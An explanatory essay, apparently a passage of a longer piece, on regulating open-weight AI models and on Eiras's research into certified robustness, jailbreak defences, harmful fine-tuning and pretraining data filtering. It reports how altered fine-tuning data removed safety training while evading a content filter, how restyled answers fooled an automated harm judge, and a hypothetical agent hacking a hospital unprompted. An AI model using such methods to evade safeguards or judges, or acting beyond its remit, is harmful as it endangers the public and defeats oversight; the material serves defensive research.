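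The advice on liability also has problems. Punishing users works if the authorities can find them and they can pay for the damage, but a person who starts a pandemic could never pay for it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill for US states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would place liability on developers, on the grounds that no victim or downstream company could absorb or insure losses on that scale. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay even if they were not careless. According to the institute's summary (2026), victims would not have to prove that the model was defective.

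Critics usually object that strict liability would slow innovation. LawAI, a legal research organisation, replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. On that reasoning, a company would still build a model that does more good than harm.

The reply is less convincing for open models. A company that sells access to a closed model collects some of the benefit as revenue, which can offset the damages. A company that gives its weights away collects much less, so full liability could deter it from releasing a model that would do far more good than harm. With no liability, it could ignore the harm. Limiting liability to severe harms the developer could have foreseen seems a better compromise. The Future of Life Institute's bill comes close to this, making the developer liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from released weights and models derived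 from them.

A draft statute by Dean W. Ball instead makes anyone who fine-tunes a model responsible for the new version as its developer. This rule is closer to the view of Eiras and colleagues, and it seems fair when a known company has made the changes. It helps much less when the person who removed the safety training is anonymous.

### The law on open-weight models

The European Union has not followed the advice to leave development alone. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts providers of some open models from part of the technical documentation. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. Mistral-7B's Apache licence would meet the licensing condition, while LLaMA-3's restrictions on use and modification probably would not. Even exempt providers must have a copyright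 policy and publish a summary of their training data, so the law makes part of the second "voluntary" practice compulsory.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a term that Eiras and colleagues called intentionally vague. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not the weights are open. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) supports this approach because a general-purpose model's capabilities can make it dangerous whatever its intended use. The Next Web reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. Restricting sales would have little effect on copies that people have already downloaded.

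In the United States, politicians seemed for a while to be moving towards the authors' position. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June 2026 that would have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models for three years. States would have kept their powers over product liability and deceptive practices, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026) welcomed the draft and other proposals from that month as a decision to regulate how people use AI and leave building it to developers. But the draft also included binding rules for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

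Congress has since moved in the opposite direction. In October Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). By early December there were three major proposals for regulating frontier AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

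The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, is the furthest from what Eiras and colleagues recommend. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability need not contradict Eiras and colleagues' advice, which concerns misuse by other people. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers without anyone asking it to, no user has misused it. Liability is harder to assign if the agent is open-weight and a stranger has fine-tuned it, because the original developer and the stranger could each blame the other.

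None of the three proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The executive branch is acting without Congress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

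Approval before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a government can't stop an open-weight model after its release. American rules have limited reach, though, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Congress could restrict American companies that host or sell those models, but a Chinese developer could still publish the weights, and people elsewhere could still download them.

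## Eiras's research on guarantees and on safe fine-tuning

Government approval before release would matter less if developers could build safeguards that nobody could remove, but so far they can't. Eiras's technical research covers two parts of this problem. Most of it is about proving that a neural network's output stays reliable, for instance when someone tampers with the input. A later paper is about how to keep a language model safe when someone fine-tunes it, which is more relevant to open models.

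### Randomized smoothing

Changing an image too slightly for people to notice can often make an accurate classifier mislabel it. Researchers have proposed many defences, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. A test can only show that a particular attack failed, whereas certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size will alter the classifier's output.

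For large networks, a leading way to get such a guarantee is randomized smoothing. Take a classifier f and an image x. Make many copies of x, add random noise to every pixel of each copy, and choose the label that f gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the chosen label stays the same under any change to the image smaller than

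R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and pB is the same probability for the second most common label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

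If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an attacker could change one pixel by 163, or 100 pixels by 16 each, without changing the label.

The proof works because changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so f can't label them very differently. Cohen and colleagues calculated the largest possible drop in the winning label's share. In the example, a change of size 0.3 could reduce that share from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, where the majority might flip. The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks far too large for other methods.

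More noise gives a larger R if the probabilities stay the same, but it also makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 cut accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so users estimate a cautious lower limit from samples, and the guarantee holds with very high probability but not with certainty. If the samples in the example showed only that pA is at least 0.85 and pB at most 0.15, R would fall to 0.52.

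### ANCER

With equal noise in every direction, the guarantee covers a ball around the image. The ball can't extend past the nearest point where the label changes, even if the label is stable much further out in other directions. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, use different amounts of noise for different pixels. If σᵢ is the noise on pixel i, and δᵢ is the change to that pixel, the label is guaranteed as long as

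√(Σ δᵢ²/σᵢ²) ≤ r, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

This region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that extends a distance of σᵢ × r along axis i. For an image with only two pixels and the same probabilities as before, r = 1.28. If σ is 0.5 for both pixels, the region is a circle with radius 0.64 and area 1.29. Doubling the noise on one pixel turns the circle into an ellipse that extends 0.64 along one axis and 1.28 along the other, which doubles the certified area to 2.58.

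That assumes the probabilities stay the same, but they often change when the noise increases. For each image, ANCER therefore searches for the combination of noise levels that gives the largest volume. It is also designed to keep the ellipsoid large enough to contain the best ball that an earlier method could certify.

The table shows results for networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method. An image counts as certified if the classifier labels it correctly and the guarantee covers a ball of radius 0.5 or more.

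| | Same noise for all images | Noise level chosen per image | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images), certified | 51% | 62% | 77% |
| ImageNet, certified | 56% | 59% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, time per image | 1.6 s | 1.8 s | 2.7 s |
| ImageNet, time per image | 109.5 s | 136.0 s | 147.0 s |

The comparison is fair to the older methods because it counts only the largest ball inside each ellipsoid. The gain in volume was bigger. On CIFAR-10, the average radius of a ball with the same volume as the certified region rose from 0.72 to 1.77. But volume matters less for security, since an attacker can choose the direction in which the region is thinnest. ANCER also did worse than an older method at some larger radii on one of the three kinds of CIFAR-10 network tested.

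ANCER adds a modest amount of time per image, but it also needs extra memory. Because it uses different noise for each image, two similar images could receive overlapping regions with different labels, making the guarantees contradictory. To prevent this, the system has to store every region it certifies and check new images against them, so it gets slower as it handles more images. Eiras and colleagues suggest using it offline, where speed isn't critical.

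### Guarantees beyond images

Eiras has also worked on guarantees for neural networks that solve equations from physics, such as those for how a pollutant spreads through groundwater. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2024) introduces ∂-CROWN, which divides the full range of times and positions into small pieces and calculates an upper limit on the error in each. The error is how badly the network's answer violates the equation, which is not the same as its distance from the true solution. For one published groundwater network, the largest error in 10,000 random checks was 0.0011, but in a million checks it was 21.09. ∂-CROWN proved that the error never exceeds 21.34. The proof took about four weeks to compute on a laptop.

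Safety tests of language models have the same weakness as those 10,000 checks, because they cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Guarantees would therefore be very useful, but the methods for images don't transfer easily, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. According to *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), the bell-curve noise used for images isn't well defined for text.

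SmoothLLM is a defence against prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's answers are harmful. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small open-weight models and found that the attacks' success rate fell as more characters changed but never reached zero. They propose a weaker guarantee that allows for some attacks to succeed. The user has to estimate how many will succeed using known attacks, so the guarantee may not hold against a new kind.

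Another approach limits the subjects a model will discuss. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to cap the probability that a model answers outside its intended subject, even when someone tries to make it do so. This would suit a chatbot that should discuss only tax returns. It is less useful for a general assistant, and it doesn't prevent harmful answers within the permitted subject.

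None of these guarantees protects a model whose weights are public. Whoever runs the model has to apply the smoothing, so a person who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. They can also fine-tune the model, after which any guarantee about the original no longer applies.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

Companies often fine-tune a model on examples of a single task to make it better at that task. Earlier researchers had found that harmless data could weaken safety training if it taught a model to follow instructions in general. After fine-tuning on two datasets of this kind, models complied with 16% and 12% of harmful instructions.

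In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR conference, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) studied seven public datasets in which each question has a correct answer. The datasets include true-or-false questions, maths problems, multiple choice and sentence completion. Most of their experiments used LLaMA-2 7B, a small open-weight model, because they could control every detail of its fine-tuning.

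After fine-tuning on ordinary task data, the models complied with none of the harmful instructions in one test. In another, they complied less often than the original model, which complied 19% of the time. This is good news for open models, because freedom to adapt a model is one of the main benefits of openness claimed in the 2024 policy report. A business that fine-tunes an open model for one job probably won't remove its safety training by accident, at least if its data resembles these datasets.

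The researchers then altered the same datasets the way a malicious user might. On six of the seven datasets, at least one kind of alteration produced a model that complied with 25% or more of the harmful instructions. A standard content filter flagged fewer than 1% of the altered examples.

Similar data worked on GPT-3.5, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The researchers tried only one of the seven datasets because of the expense. In the worst case, the fine-tuned model complied with 56% of the harmful instructions, up from 0% before fine-tuning. The rates in the paper come from an automated judge, a language model trained to recognise harmful answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) later found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of harmful answers raised the share this judge missed from 12% to 36%, so some of the true rates may be higher.

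### A defence for providers

A provider can mix safety examples, in which a model refuses harmful requests, into a customer's data before fine-tuning. But these examples usually look nothing like the customer's data, so the model may learn to refuse harmful requests written in the style of the safety examples and still comply with those written in the style of the customer's data.

Eiras and colleagues therefore have another language model rewrite the safety examples in the format and style of the customer's data. The content stays the same, so the model is still trained on harmful requests followed by refusals. The provider doesn't need to know whether a customer is malicious or what the customer did to the data.

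On GPT-3.5, where safety examples made up 10% of the mix, the rewritten examples reduced the worst harmful-response rate from 56% to 0%, while ordinary safety examples reduced it only to 24%. The model's accuracy on the task didn't suffer in that case. On LLaMA-2, a mix with 1% rewritten examples usually brought the rate below 5%.

The defence has drawbacks. The provider may have to rewrite the whole safety dataset for each customer, which takes computing power. Accuracy fell slightly in some of the LLaMA-2 experiments. Models trained this way also refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How do I shoot a photo?", more often than models trained with ordinary safety examples, though less often than the original LLaMA-2, which refused 78% of them. The researchers also warn that an attacker could design data to interfere with the rewriting, which they didn't test. All the models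 in the study are now old and weak, so a provider would need to repeat the tests on current ones.

Later research on safeguards added after pre-training has been discouraging. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that attackers can consistently undo existing protections on released models within several hundred fine-tuning steps (small updates to the weights) or fewer. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refers to a "present lack of robust and effective posttraining safeguards". These failures mostly involve attackers who control the fine-tuning, so they don't show that rewritten safety examples fail when a provider controls it.

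An open-weight developer gives up that control. Eiras and his co-authors write that "it is impossible to prevent malicious actors from using harmful data" to fine-tune released weights. A company that hosts open models could use the defence on its own service, but a malicious customer could download the same model and fine-tune it elsewhere.

The study therefore counts both for and against the policy report's claim that closed models are not clearly safer. A leading closed provider's safeguards were weak in 2024, but the provider could have fixed the problem easily.

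### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If attackers can remove any safeguard that a developer adds at the end of training, the developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and Casper's team, from Oxford, AISI and the research group EleutherAI, removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models from scratch. Their strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the total. A more precise version had a small language model review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

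The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. When the team fine-tuned them on text about dangerous biology, they resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, more than ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those other safeguards but made no difference to the filtered models.

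*Open-Source AI Safety* (2025), an account of the work by the Oxford college Christ Church, quotes Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, conceding that 10,000 steps is not very many and that anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, since the fairly harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create. But they don't know how much dangerous data an attacker would need.

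Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Another safeguard helped with this, but none of the team's defences, alone or combined, held when someone both fine-tuned the model and gave it the information. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and 6.9-billion-parameter models that were weak even for their size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the biology it still knows.

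Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general behaviour. The team found that removing toxic text didn't consistently make a model harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes, probably because being abusive doesn't require rare facts. Filtering is therefore a promising safeguard against biological weapons but probably not against harassment or fraud. Hacking knowledge would also be difficult to filter out, since much of it is ordinary programming.

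Research in 2026 has mostly strengthened the case for filtering pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models. Developers of biological models, which work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, already use filtering. For example, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. It is still unclear whether the findings from language models apply to biological models.

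A developer can also actively suppress a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with updates that made the model worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text, their billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as one trained with filtering alone.

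In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the Deep Ignorance result. They argue from theory and some short experiments that removing information doesn't by itself guarantee that a model will resist fine-tuning. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed resistance to harmful fine-tuning as unsolved.

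Filtering training data is one of the few safeguards for open-weight models that may last after release, but developers have to choose it before training starts. Outsiders also need a way to check it. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had said they filter their data, but that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they tested the result. Publishing those details would fit the policy report's advice on transparency and let others judge how much protection a model has before anyone can download it.
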